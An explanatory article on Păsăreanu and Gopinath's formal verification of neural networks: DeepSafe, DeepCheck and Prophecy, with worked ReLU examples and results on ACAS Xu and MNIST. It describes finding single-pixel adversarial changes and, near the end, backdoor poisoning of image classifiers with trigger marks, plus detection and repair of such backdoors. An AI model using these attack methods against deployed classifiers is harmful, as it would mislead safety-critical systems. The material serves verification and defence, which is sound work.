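# Corina Păsăreanu and Divya Gopinath's symbolic analysis and assurance of neural networks

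## Background: proving properties of neural networks, and the NASA SafeDNN project

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer's help, to show that a program behaves as it should on every possible input. The computer scientists Corina Păsăreanu and Divya Gopinath apply its methods to neural networks, and to aircraft and other machines that contain them. Both work for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and Păsăreanu also has a post at Carnegie Mellon University. The web page of NASA's Robust Software Engineering group, which builds tools for checking mission software, lists both as members and SafeDNN (Safe Deep Neural Networks) as a project.

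In the workshop talk *Understanding and Verifying Neural Networks*, Gopinath (2021) said that SafeDNN aims to find techniques to ensure that systems containing deep networks are safe, robust and interpretable. The researchers' tools include DeepSafe, which searches for regions where a classifier's answer cannot change; DeepCheck, which runs a network on symbols instead of numbers; and Prophecy, which infers rules from neuron activations. They have also analysed TaxiNet, a Boeing system that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft.

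### Methods from ordinary software

Păsăreanu worked on conventional programs for years before turning to neural networks, and the methods she brought to networks come from that work. One is model checking, an automated technique that determines whether a system satisfies a required property. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) addressed a problem with how engineers used model checking. They typically checked a software component against all possible environments, although the component only had to work in particular ones. The check would therefore report an error in a module that fails when another module calls it twice in a row, even if no module ever does.

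Their modified algorithm, as Giannakopoulou, Pasareanu and Barringer (2005) restated it in a journal version, has three possible results: the component satisfies the property in every environment, the component violates it in every environment, or the algorithm generates an assumption that describes exactly the environments in which the component is safe. The third result matters for TaxiNet because the environment of the aircraft's controller includes a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully guarantee.

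The other method is symbolic execution. *A survey of new trends in symbolic execution for software testing* (Păsăreanu and Visser, 2009) describes it as running a program on symbolic values in place of concrete data. When the run reaches an "if" statement, it splits in two, and each branch records the condition that leads into it. The conditions along one path together form the path condition, which describes all the inputs that follow that path. A constraint solver can then produce such an input or show that none exists. *Generalized Symbolic Execution for Model Checking and Testing* (Khurshid, Păsăreanu and Visser, 2003) combined the technique with model checking. In 2008, Păsăreanu, Mehlitz and colleagues presented Symbolic Java PathFinder, which uses symbolic execution to generate test cases for safety-critical software.

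### Why networks are hard to verify

Proving that a neural network is correct requires a statement of what "correct" means, and networks usually come without one. For example, nobody has a formula that defines which pictures show a seven. In the paper that introduced Prophecy, *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues point out that designers of traditional safety-critical software commonly write requirements, whereas a network only learns from examples.

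Size is another obstacle. In *SafeDNN*, an overview talk on the project, Păsăreanu lists the networks' dense interconnections and huge input spaces as barriers to both thorough testing and proof. Even for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, which are tiny by current standards, 256 shades per pixel allow more than 10^1888 possible images.

Neural networks are also fragile. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a network's answer wrong. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) trace the observation to a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found the weakness in even the most accurate image classifiers. Adding worst-case perturbed inputs to the training data helps, but Cordeiro and colleagues still call the problem unresolved.

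The weakness does at least suggest something to prove. Write F(x) for the label that a classifier gives to input x. The classifier is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

for every x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x).

The bars stand for a distance. A common choice is the largest change in any single coordinate, so for an image, ε limits how much each pixel's value may change. Testing alone cannot establish the formula, because it covers infinitely many inputs, almost none of them in any data set. The formula guarantees only that the label stays the same within distance ε of x. The label at x may still be wrong, and images outside that radius may be labeled differently. People settle for small regions around known examples partly because, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use.

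### A ReLU network small enough to work by hand

A feed-forward network passes numbers through successive layers of units called neurons. Each neuron in a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) adds up the previous layer's outputs, each multiplied by a weight. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, written as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is "on" when the sum is positive and "off" otherwise.

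Gopinath and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two output scores. With letters for the neurons, it reads:

- first layer: a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- second layer: c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)
- scores: y₁ = c − d and y₂ = −c + d

The higher score gives the label, class 1 or class 2.

For the input (1, −1), the first layer gives a = ReLU(2) = 2 and b = ReLU(0) = 0. The second layer gives c = ReLU(1) = 1 and d = ReLU(−1) = 0. The scores are therefore (1, −1), and the label is class 1. Neurons a and c are on, while b and d are off.

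Now keep that on/off pattern and let the input vary. Since a is on, it equals x₁ − x₂. Since b and d are off, both are zero. That leaves c = 0.5(x₁ − x₂), and the scores become

y₁ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = −0.5(x₁ − x₂).

The max has disappeared, so the network is a linear function. The same function applies to every input with x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, because these inequalities turn a on and b off, which determines the states of c and d. The input (0, 1) turns b and d on and a and c off, so a different linear function applies: y₁ = −0.1(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = 0.1(x₁ + x₂), which makes the label class 2. Gopinath and colleagues prove in general that, for all inputs that turn on the same neurons of a ReLU network, the output is a fixed linear function of the input plus a constant.

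An activation pattern specifies which neurons are on and which are off, and any neuron it leaves out may be either. For example, "a on, b off" is a pattern, and so is the full list of four states. The papers also call this a decision pattern.

Analysing a ReLU network resembles symbolic execution of a program. Each ReLU neuron computes "if z > 0 then z, else 0", so a full activation pattern corresponds to one path through a program, and the inequalities x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 are its path condition. Gopinath and colleagues draw this comparison themselves, and the similarity is why techniques built for Java programs can be applied to neural networks. The difficulty is the number of paths. Four neurons allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns, of which only six can occur in the small network. Three hundred neurons allow 2³⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and even if most of those are impossible, no program can check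 the rest one at a time.

### What a verifier does with a query

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove that a property holds for every input in a region, without listing the patterns. The user supplies the network, the region and a description of a bad output, and the verifier searches the region for an input that produces one. "Satisfiable" means that such an input exists, and this counterexample disproves the property. "Unsatisfiable" means that none exists, which proves the property for the whole region. If the time limit runs out first, the result is inconclusive.

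The small network shows how a search can avoid most of the patterns. Suppose that each coordinate of (1, −1) may change by up to 0.5, and ask whether any point in the resulting square has y₂ ≥ y₁. Everywhere in the square x₁ − x₂ is at least 1, so a is always on. The sum x₁ + x₂ runs from −1 to 1, so b may be on or off, and the search must split into two cases:

- With b off, c is 0.5a, which is at least 0.5, and d is zero.
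- With b on, the sum going into c is 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂, again at least 0.5, and the sum going into d is −0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂, at most −0.5, so d is zero once more.

In both cases y₁ is positive and y₂ is negative, so the query is unsatisfiable and the network is robust throughout the square. But if each coordinate can change by 2, the square includes (0, 1), which belongs to class 2, and a verifier can return that point as a counterexample.

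Guy Katz and colleagues published the verifier Reluplex in 2017 and its successor Marabou in 2019. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, with rules for ReLU neurons, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when necessary. SafeDNN's tools send their queries to Reluplex and Marabou, so the verifiers' speed limited what the project could prove.

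### ACAS Xu and MNIST

Two test subjects recur in the work on individual networks. One is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score, whereas the usual convention is to choose the highest. Unusually, ACAS Xu has written requirements, in the form of properties that its engineers said the networks should satisfy. One of these, as Cordeiro and colleagues report, is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

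MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and one of ten labels. The labels are its only specification, so researchers mostly verify the local robustness of networks trained on it. Misreading an MNIST digit isn't dangerous, so a proof about such a network serves to demonstrate a method. Proofs about ACAS Xu have more practical importance because that system is meant to keep aircraft apart.

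### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved a great deal since the first SafeDNN papers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the thirteen tools that competed that summer, which did not include Marabou. The standard ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 queries. When researchers first ran them, some took days and some never finished. In 2026 three tools decided all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of the three, Vibecheck, finished second overall. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months.

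The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to compute bounds on the neurons' values and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose, much as in the hand calculation above. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. These included all 18 on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, for perturbations ranging from a single pixel to the entire image.

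Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty, though. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 38 of 60 robustness queries about image classifiers, 36 of which had been chosen because it had previously taken more than 100 seconds on them or failed to solve them. On two cut-down vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it proved robustness for 123 of 200 images, with each pixel allowed to change by 1/255 of its range. A tool named ACT returned "unsatisfiable" for all 200. That result is somewhat suspect because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that a standard attack could break, so incorrect "unsatisfiable" answers would mostly go unpenalized. ACT also gave three incorrect results on ACAS Xu.

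Verifiers have bugs. The organisers took away 150 points for an incorrect result and gave 10 for a correct one, yet they counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from α,β-CROWN. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real arithmetic, while the network runs on rounded numbers, so an input very close to a decision boundary can fall on either side. Ladner and colleagues have a longer-term goal of requiring a proof for every "unsatisfiable" result.

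## DeepSafe and DeepCheck: a classifier's behaviour around known inputs

A verifier can prove that a classifier gives one label throughout a region, but someone has to choose the region. Researchers had mostly used small balls around individual inputs. A rule that any two inputs closer than ε get the same label can't hold across the whole input space, because it fails wherever two classes meet. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) proposed using labelled data to find the regions. They reasoned that where many inputs with the same label lie close together, the points between them should have that label too.

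### From labelled data to regions

DeepSafe starts with k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting points into k groups. It picks k random points as centres and assigns every data point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its group and reassigns the points, and repeats these two steps until no point changes group.

Ordinary k-means ignores labels, so a cluster may contain inputs with different labels. DeepSafe first runs k-means with k set to the number of labels. If a resulting cluster contains three labels, for example, DeepSafe runs k-means again on that cluster alone with k = 3, and it keeps splitting until every cluster has a single label. In the preprint's example of stars and circles on a plane, the first pass produces two mixed clusters, and further splitting produces five single-label ones, three of stars and two of circles.

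DeepSafe then sets each cluster's radius, r, to the average distance from the centre to the members. This leaves some members outside the region, but a radius reaching the farthest member would include outer parts that are often sparse and may run into another class. DeepSafe ranks the clusters by density, n/r, where n is the number of members, and checks the densest first, because in a sparse cluster the known inputs are weak evidence about the points between them.

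### One query for each wrong label

Let cen be a cluster's centre and l its label. For each wrong label l′, DeepSafe asks the verifier Reluplex whether

there is an x such that ‖x − cen‖₁ ≤ r and score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l).

The subscript 1 stands for the L1 distance, which is the sum of the changes in all coordinates. (For ACAS Xu, where the lowest score wins, the comparison has to be reversed.)

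If the query is unsatisfiable, l scores higher than l′ everywhere in the region, so no input there gets the label l′. Gopinath and colleagues call this targeted robustness. If the queries for all the wrong labels are unsatisfiable, every input in the region gets the label l. A counterexample is a point where l′ scores at least as high as l, but it may not get the label l′, because a third label may score higher than both.

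Targeted robustness is useful because some mistakes matter more than others. Suppose a network in a self-driving car classifies traffic lights as red, yellow or green. Confusing red with green could be disastrous, but mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable. For a region of green lights, an engineer could accept a proof that rules out "red", even if the verifier finds an image that the network classifies as yellow.

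The small regions also make verification easier, because the verifier has to split fewer neurons into on and off cases. DeepSafe starts with the wrong label that scores best at the centre, since that label is the most likely to have a counterexample. Reluplex usually finds a counterexample faster than it proves there is none. The queries are independent, so they can run in parallel.

### Results on ACAS Xu and MNIST

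Gopinath and colleagues applied DeepSafe to one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using 2,662,704 labelled inputs. Clustering produced 7,100 clusters with more than one input and 146 with only one. They ran Reluplex on the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster:

- For 18 clusters, Reluplex ruled out every wrong label.
- For 9, it ruled out some wrong labels and ran out of time on the others.
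- For 3, it ran out of time on every label.
- For 6, it found counterexamples.

These add up to 36, and the preprint does not account for the other four.

The researchers consulted the network's developers about the six clusters that had counterexamples. The developers said that a counterexample was more likely to be valid if the intruder's heading and the two aircraft's speeds matched those of nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. So the researchers fixed these three coordinates and let only the intruder's distance and direction vary. They did this once with the values at the cluster's centre and once with the combination that occurred most often in the cluster.

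In two of the six clusters, Reluplex proved that these restricted regions contained no counterexamples. The two clusters are still not safe as a whole, because the original counterexamples remain at combinations of heading and speed that the developers considered less relevant. In the other four clusters, Reluplex found counterexamples even under the restrictions. In some of them, the network advised a strong left turn where a strong right turn was correct. The experts agreed that the errors were real but called them "small-range or border cases" and did not consider them crucial.

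The results on MNIST were much worse. The 60,000 training images formed 4,524 clusters with more than one image and 3,029 with only one. Gopinath and colleagues checked the ten densest with 90 queries, and Reluplex returned counterexamples for 88. Both exceptions came from the two densest clusters and concerned the label with the lowest score at the centre. The researchers converted the counterexamples to images and inspected them, including some that the network read as 8, 4 and 3. The counterexamples did not surprise them, because other work had already shown how easily small changes make MNIST networks misclassify images.

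Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2018) presented a revised version, *DeepSafe*, at a verification conference, again with both networks. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018), a white paper from the same month, reports larger numbers for ACAS Xu, with proofs for 177 regions, 125 for every wrong label and 52 for particular ones. One region is centred at (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) after the five inputs are rescaled, and the network outputs "clear of conflict" for everything within an L1 distance of 0.28 from that centre. The white paper also corrects the preprint, which describes the network as having eight hidden layers of 300 neurons each, when 300 is the total.

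### How much the proofs cover

The first ACAS Xu experiment checked fewer than 1% of the clusters, and its proofs cover only part of the region around each of those. DeepSafe clustered the inputs by straight-line (L2) distance, but Reluplex cannot express that distance, so the query uses the L1 distance with the same r. The preprint justifies the switch by stating that the L1 distance is never larger than the L2 distance, but it is never smaller. If one coordinate changes by 3 and another by 4, the L1 distance is 7 and the L2 distance is 5. The query therefore leaves out inputs that are within r by L2 distance but not by L1.

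The preprint's conclusion holds despite the slip. A point within L1 distance r of the centre is also within L2 distance r, so any counterexample Reluplex finds is inside the intended region. But in five dimensions, an L1 ball has only about 5% of the volume of the L2 ball with the same radius. So when an ACAS Xu cluster is called "safe", Reluplex has checked only that fraction of the region the clustering picked out.

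DeepSafe also relies on a more basic assumption, which Gopinath and colleagues openly state as a hypothesis, that every point in the region should have the same label. This hypothesis comes from the data, and Reluplex can't check it because it proves only what the network does. If the data are unrepresentative, the cluster's label can be wrong for part of the region, and the proof will still succeed if the network assigns that label throughout.

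This concern is particularly serious for ACAS Xu because the labels are the network's own outputs. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, experts listed important values for each of the five inputs, and the researchers ran the network on every combination and had the resulting advisories verified. The labels are therefore only as reliable as that check, which the white paper does not describe. Without it, the proofs would show that the network is consistent between the grid points, but not that its advice is right.

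Clark Barrett, a co-author of DeepSafe, later worked with Irfan, Julian and colleagues on *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, which had a better source of labels. They trained 50 networks to imitate a lookup table from an early prototype of a related system, so they could take the correct advisories from the table. They grouped neighbouring table entries with the same advisory into boxes and checked a sample of the boxes with Marabou. When Marabou found a counterexample, they split the box into smaller ones and checked those, down to a minimum size. This gave them the fraction of each box's volume that was robust, whereas in DeepSafe a single counterexample stops a whole region from counting as robust.

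The networks were not robust everywhere. Irfan and colleagues then analysed how an aircraft following the networks' advice would move, and showed that it would still avoid a collision under their assumptions about its motion. At least in this model, a network can therefore be safe to follow even if it fails a robustness check.

In *Verification of the learned model*, which offers guidance for engineers, Grese and Păsăreanu revise the method by using Marabou to find how large a radius around a cluster's centre they can verify, instead of fixing r in advance. They suggest storing the verified regions so that a system in operation can check whether a new input falls inside one. If it doesn't, the proofs offer no support for the network's answer, and the 2018 white paper proposes that the system then take some fail-safe action.

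Listing all the safe regions is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a large logic puzzle, so finding them all is unrealistic. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) therefore uses a faster method that gives a probabilistic guarantee. Partial coverage can still be useful. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which advises developers on how to argue that a learned component is safe, uses DeepSafe as an example of formal verification.

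### DeepCheck: following one input through the network

An L1 limit restricts the total change to an image, so a counterexample may concentrate all of it in a few pixels. In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Gopinath, Wang and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which only one or two pixels change. Their tool, DeepCheck, translates a ReLU network into an ordinary program with one "if" statement for each neuron.

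DeepCheck runs this program on a real image and records the path condition. Following one image's path takes little computation, however many other paths the network has.

During the run, DeepCheck also stores a list of coefficients, one per input, that express each neuron's value as a linear function of the inputs. To compute a neuron's list, DeepCheck multiplies the previous layer's lists by the weights and adds them up. If the neuron is off, DeepCheck sets every coefficient to zero.

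The small network from the background section shows the procedure. For the input (1, −1), the run goes as follows:

| Unit | Weighted sum | State | Coefficients of x₁ and x₂ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | on | 1, −1 |
| b | 0 | off | 0, 0 |
| c | 1 | on | 0.5, −0.5 |
| d | −1 | off | 0, 0 |
| y₁ | 1 | (score) | 0.5, −0.5 |

The last row gives y₁ = 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, the same expression as in the earlier hand calculation.

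Gopinath and colleagues use the coefficients to rank pixels by their importance for the label that the network chose. They define three scores:

- **co** is the pixel's coefficient in the expression for that label's score.
- **abs** is the absolute value of the coefficient.
- **coi** is the coefficient multiplied by the pixel's value in this image.

In the example, co is 0.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂, so raising x₂ would lower the score for class 1. But x₂ is −1, so its coi is (−0.5) × (−1) = 0.5, the same as for x₁, and the two inputs contribute equally to that score, which is 1. The abs score is also 0.5 for both, because a small change in either would move y₁ by the same amount.

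These rankings are similar to those from existing methods. Within one activation pattern, a pixel's coefficient is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel, and researchers had already used derivatives, their absolute values and their products with the input to explain image classifiers. Symbolic execution adds the path condition, which defines exactly where the linear expression holds.

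### Changing one or two pixels

To look for a harmful change, DeepCheck treats one or two pixels as unknowns and keeps the rest fixed. It then uses a constraint solver to find values that satisfy the path condition, stay within the permitted range, and give another label the highest score. These requirements are all linear inequalities in one or two unknowns. The altered image must activate the same neurons as the original, so the coefficients remain valid.

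Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a very small MNIST classifier, with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of ten neurons each and ten output scores. Its accuracy was 92%, which is low for MNIST. In their main example, an image of a 3, only one pixel could change the label by itself. Turning it black changed the label to 8. A scan from the top left corner reached this pixel on the 346th try. Ranking the pixels by the coi score put it 21st, but the co score put it 169th and the abs score 254th.

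They then took the top 5% of pixels by coi, 39 in all, and tested all 741 pairs. Ninety-three pairs could change the label. These included all 38 pairs containing the pixel that could already change the label alone, so those 38 add nothing new. In the other 55 pairs, neither pixel could change the label alone.

The full experiment used one training image for each digit:

| Digit | Pixels that work alone | Tries in a plain scan | Tries in coi order | Pairs that work, of 741 |
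|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 244 | 1 | 548 |
| 1 | 4 | 489 | 6 | 198 |
| 2 | 1 | 516 | 19 | 48 |
| 3 | 1 | 346 | 21 | 93 |
| 4 | 6 | 71 | 1 | 260 |
| 5 | 36 | 103 | 1 | 463 |
| 6 | 1 | 486 | 2 | 287 |
| 7 | 47 | 156 | 1 | 651 |
| 8 | 2 | 211 | 19 | 111 |
| 9 | 3 | 240 | 13 | 171 |

Every image had at least one vulnerable pixel, and the coi ranking always found one sooner than the plain scan. For seven of the digits, the two top-ranked pixels were a successful pair, though in five of these one pixel was enough. The experiment used only ten images and one weak network, so it shows that the method works but not how common such pixels are in better classifiers.

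Anyone can confirm a change that DeepCheck finds by running the network on the altered image, but a search that finds none shows very little, because it covers only one activation pattern. In the small network, suppose x₁ stays at 1 and x₂ varies from its original value of −1. The path condition includes x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so x₂ cannot exceed −1. The label is always class 1 in that range, so the search finds nothing. Yet at x₂ = 2, neuron a turns off and b turns on, the scores become y₁ = −0.3 and y₂ = 0.3, and the label switches to class 2. The MNIST classifier has 30 hidden neurons, which allow about a billion patterns, and DeepCheck examines only one for each image.

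The researchers later translated networks into Java so that they could analyse them with a more general tool, Symbolic PathFinder (*NEUROSPF*; Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021). It can explore branches other than the one a given image takes. In a demonstration, they let one pixel vary in an image of an 8, and after 54 seconds the tool found that raising the pixel's value from 0 to 218 made the network classify the image as a 9. They warned that the analysis would probably not scale to varying every pixel in an image, which current verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can do.

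## Prophecy: inferring rules from neuron activations

DeepCheck's analysis of an image holds only for inputs that put every neuron in the same state, and there may be very few of those. A handful of neurons may be enough to guarantee the label, and a pattern that mentions only those covers more inputs. Prophecy, which Gopinath and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches for such patterns. It expresses them as rules of the form

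for every x: σ(x) implies P(F(x)).

Here σ is an activation pattern, F(x) is the network's output, and P is a condition on the output, such as "class 1 has the highest score". A rule's support is the number of inputs in a data set that satisfy σ. The researchers hoped these rules could act as the written specification that networks usually lack.

### Input properties and layer properties

A rule is an input property if its pattern includes, for every neuron it mentions, all the neurons that feed into that neuron. In the small network from the background section, "a on, b off" qualifies because a and b receive only the inputs. It covers the inputs with x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. As calculated in that section, y₁ is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ is −y₁ for all these inputs, so the label is always class 1.

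These inequalities describe a convex wedge of the plane, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the wedge stays inside it. Gopinath and colleagues prove that every input property describes a convex region. A first-layer neuron receives a weighted sum of the inputs, so fixing its state adds one linear inequality. Once the pattern fixes the whole first layer, each of that layer's outputs is either zero or a linear expression in the inputs. The sum going into a second-layer neuron is then also linear in the inputs, so fixing that neuron's state adds another linear inequality. The same argument applies to each later layer, and any set of points defined by linear inequalities is convex.

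A layer property mentions neurons in only one hidden layer and leaves the earlier layers free. For example, "c on, d off" guarantees class 1, because it makes y₁ equal to c and y₂ equal to −c. Neuron c can only be on if a is on, but b may be in either state, so the rule covers two convex regions:

- With b off, it covers the wedge above.
- With b on, it covers the inputs with x₁ + x₂ > 0 and 3x₁ > 7x₂.

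The input (1, 0) is in the second region, so the layer property covers it but the input property does not. In general, each combination of earlier states compatible with a layer property contributes one convex region. The two regions here join into a larger wedge, but a union of convex regions isn't always convex.

Layer properties tend to hold for many more inputs than input properties do. Gopinath and colleagues list 22 input properties for an MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons. Half of them held for 19 or fewer training images, and one, which fixed all 100 neurons, held for only one image. A layer property for the digit 0, which fixed six neurons in the seventh layer, held for 5,333 images. New images generated from an input property looked alike, while those generated from a layer property showed the same digit in different handwriting.

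### Relaxing one input's pattern

To find an input property, Prophecy starts from an input that has the desired output and records the state of every neuron. It uses a verifier (Reluplex, in 2019) to check whether this full pattern guarantees the output. If it doesn't, Prophecy adds the output condition to the pattern. The output scores are linear functions of the input within the pattern, so a condition such as y₁ > y₂ is one more linear inequality.

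If the full pattern guarantees the output, Prophecy drops whole layers from it, starting with the last, and calls the verifier after each drop. When a proof fails, Prophecy restores the layer it just dropped and tries to drop that layer's neurons one at a time.

For the input (1, −1), the full pattern is "a on, b off, c on, d off". The proof still succeeds without c and d, but it fails if a and b are dropped too, because no conditions remain to exclude class 2. Prophecy therefore restores the first layer's conditions. It can't drop b, because (4, 3) also turns a on and belongs to class 2. It also can't drop a, because (−1, 0) turns b off but gives both classes a score of zero. The resulting pattern is "a on, b off".

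### Learning rules from recorded activations

The procedure above calls the verifier at every step, which is slow. For layer properties, Prophecy therefore learns candidate rules from data and only then tries to prove them. It runs the network on many inputs, records which neurons in one layer are on, and trains a decision tree on the results. A decision tree sorts examples by asking a series of questions, in this case whether a particular neuron is on. Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with five inputs to the small network:

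| Input | a | b | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

The tree first separates the inputs by the state of a. The only input with a off is not in class 1. Among the others, both inputs with b off are in class 1, which gives the rule "a on, b off" with a support of two. The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) both have a and b on but have different labels, so Prophecy discards their branch.

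A rule that fits the data may still be false. "b off" alone also fits all five inputs, but it fails at (−1, 0). Prophecy therefore sends each rule to the verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Prophecy strengthens the rule by adding every neuron in the layer that has the same state for all the supporting inputs. If the proof fails again, Prophecy fixes the whole layer to the states it has for one supporting input. If this proof also fails, Prophecy discards the rule.

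### Splitting proofs about ACAS Xu

Gopinath and colleagues learned layer properties for one ACAS Xu network from 384,221 inputs with known labels. The rule with the most support was for "clear of conflict" and used the fifth of the six hidden layers. It held for 109,417 inputs, or 28% of the data. Reluplex could not prove the rule as learned, but it proved a strengthened version within five minutes.

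The researchers also used rules to find out which inputs affected the network's output. In one case, they determined that when the intruder was directly behind the aircraft, with its distance and heading fixed, the network would advise "clear of conflict" whatever the two aircraft's speeds. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and new.

The layer-5 rule was most useful for splitting up difficult proofs. Suppose an engineer wants to show that A implies B, where A describes a set of inputs and B is the correct advisory. If a pattern σ is available, the engineer can prove that A implies σ and that σ implies B. The first proof involves only the layers up to σ, and the second can be reused for other properties with the same advisory. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three properties that other researchers had already checked with Reluplex:

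| Property | Direct proof | Using the layer-5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes in total |
| 2 | unfinished after 12 hours | longest parallel job 2 h 10 min |
| 3 | about 5 hours | longest parallel job 1 h 30 min |

For property 1, all 195 data points in region A that had the right label also satisfied the rule. Proving that A implied the rule took two minutes. Proving that the rule implied the advisory took five, and succeeded only after the researchers had fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. A rule with 48 conditions can still shorten a proof, but it is not a compact explanation of the network's behaviour.

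The simple split did not work for the other two properties, because the rule covered only 5,276 of the 7,618 data points in one region and 256 of the 441 in the other. So the researchers took the covered points' full activation patterns up to layer 5 and proved the advisory for each pattern separately. They then divided the rest of the region into parts and checked those in parallel.

The times for properties 2 and 3 are therefore elapsed times, and the total computation was larger. For property 3, it may have exceeded the five hours that the direct proof took. With the fastest verifiers in the 2026 competition, splitting is now mostly unnecessary for networks this small.

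### Thresholds and boxes in the 2025 tool

The 2019 prototype required users to edit its code and call the verifier themselves. In *Prophecy* (2025), Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman turned it into an automated tool, which they demonstrated in April 2026 at the International Conference on Software Engineering. The tool's rules can compare a neuron's value with any threshold, not just zero, and the tool uses Marabou for the proofs.

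For each label, the tool picks the rule with the most support. Among the supporting inputs, it finds the smallest and largest value of every input variable and of every neuron in the rule's layer. These ranges form two boxes, one around the inputs and one around the layer's values. Marabou then searches the boxes for counterexamples, with one query for each wrong label, as in DeepSafe. If some queries fail or time out, the tool repeats them with the layer's values fixed to those of a single supporting input. If necessary, it then fixes the input as well.

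A proof by this method covers fewer inputs than the rule does. In the small network, the inputs that support "a on, b off" are (0, −1) and (1, −1). The box around them is the line segment where x₂ = −1 and x₁ lies between 0 and 1, but the rule holds throughout an infinite wedge. Similarly, if a pixel is black in all the supporting images, the proof covers only images in which that pixel is black. The last step always succeeds, because it checks a single input whose label is already known, so its success shows no more than running the network once would.

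The researchers tried the tool on an MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers, followed by fully connected layers of 32 and 10 neurons. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, using the original boxes. The rule had a support of 4,332 training images. On separate test images, its precision (the share of images satisfying the rule that were correctly classified as 5) was 100%. Its recall (the share of correctly classified 5s that satisfied the rule) was 78%.

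The proof is less impressive than it looks from these numbers, because the rule uses the last layer, which has ten neurons. It requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and eight of the others to stay below 1,779. If these neurons are the scores for the ten digits, as their number and position suggest, the rule already excludes every wrong label except 9. Gopinath and colleagues had warned in 2019 that rules from layers too close to the output are uninteresting.

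A rule for the digit 2 used the 32-neuron layer and was harder to prove. In 20 minutes, Marabou ruled out the labels 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. This is a targeted robustness result for six of the nine wrong labels.

### Using rules without proving them

An unproved rule can be useful if it holds reliably on new data. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues used unproved rules to speed up a larger MNIST network. Whenever an image satisfied a rule at an early layer, they returned the rule's label and skipped the remaining layers. This cut running time by 22% and reduced accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

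Rules can also guide repairs. In *NNrepair*, Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) compared each misclassified image with a rule for its correct label to find neurons in the wrong state. A constraint solver then searched for small changes to the weights feeding those neurons that would make the image satisfy the rule, without changing the classification of images the network already got right.

They tested repair on a poisoned MNIST network. In a poisoning attack, someone adds a mark, such as a white square, to part of the training data so that the network learns to give a particular label whenever the mark appears. This network classified 10.4% of the marked images correctly. The repair guided by rules raised that by 1.8 percentage points, while changing weights in the last layer, which doesn't use the rules as targets, raised it by 45.6 points.

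*AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used Prophecy's rules to detect poisoned images, adding thresholds to the rules and learning which neuron values went with misclassification. On a traffic-sign network, the rules caught 95.4% of the poisoned images and let through 99.5% of the clean ones. Two existing methods, STRIP and NeuralCleanse, caught none of the poisoned signs. Unlike them, though, AntidoteRT needs some images already known to be poisoned. On MNIST, its detection rate fell from 86% to 54% with 50 such images instead of 1,250.

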